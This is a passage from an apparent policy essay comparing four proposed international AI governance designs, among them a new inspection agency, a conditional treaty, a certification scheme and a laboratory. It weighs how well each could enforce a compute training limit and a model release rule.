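The new agency comes closest to meeting the requirements of the example treaty's training limit, because it could count chips, enter sites and order a pause quickly. It is also the least likely to be created soon. Akash Wasil's objection to an "IAEA for AI", that enforcement depends on the great powers, fully applies to it.

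The conditional treaty and certification are both better suited to the release rule. The conditional treaty gives the institutes the clearest role, but certification has a better way of checking them, so a treaty could combine the two. Each national institute would test its own country's models, and an international body would grade the institutes and have others repeat a sample of the tests. Neither design deals well with a military laboratory that never releases anything. Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military models but leave enforcement to governments.

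Of the four designs, only the laboratory could start without another country's consent. It would not conduct inspections or issue findings, but the other three could use its sensors. None of the four provides for a preparatory commission.
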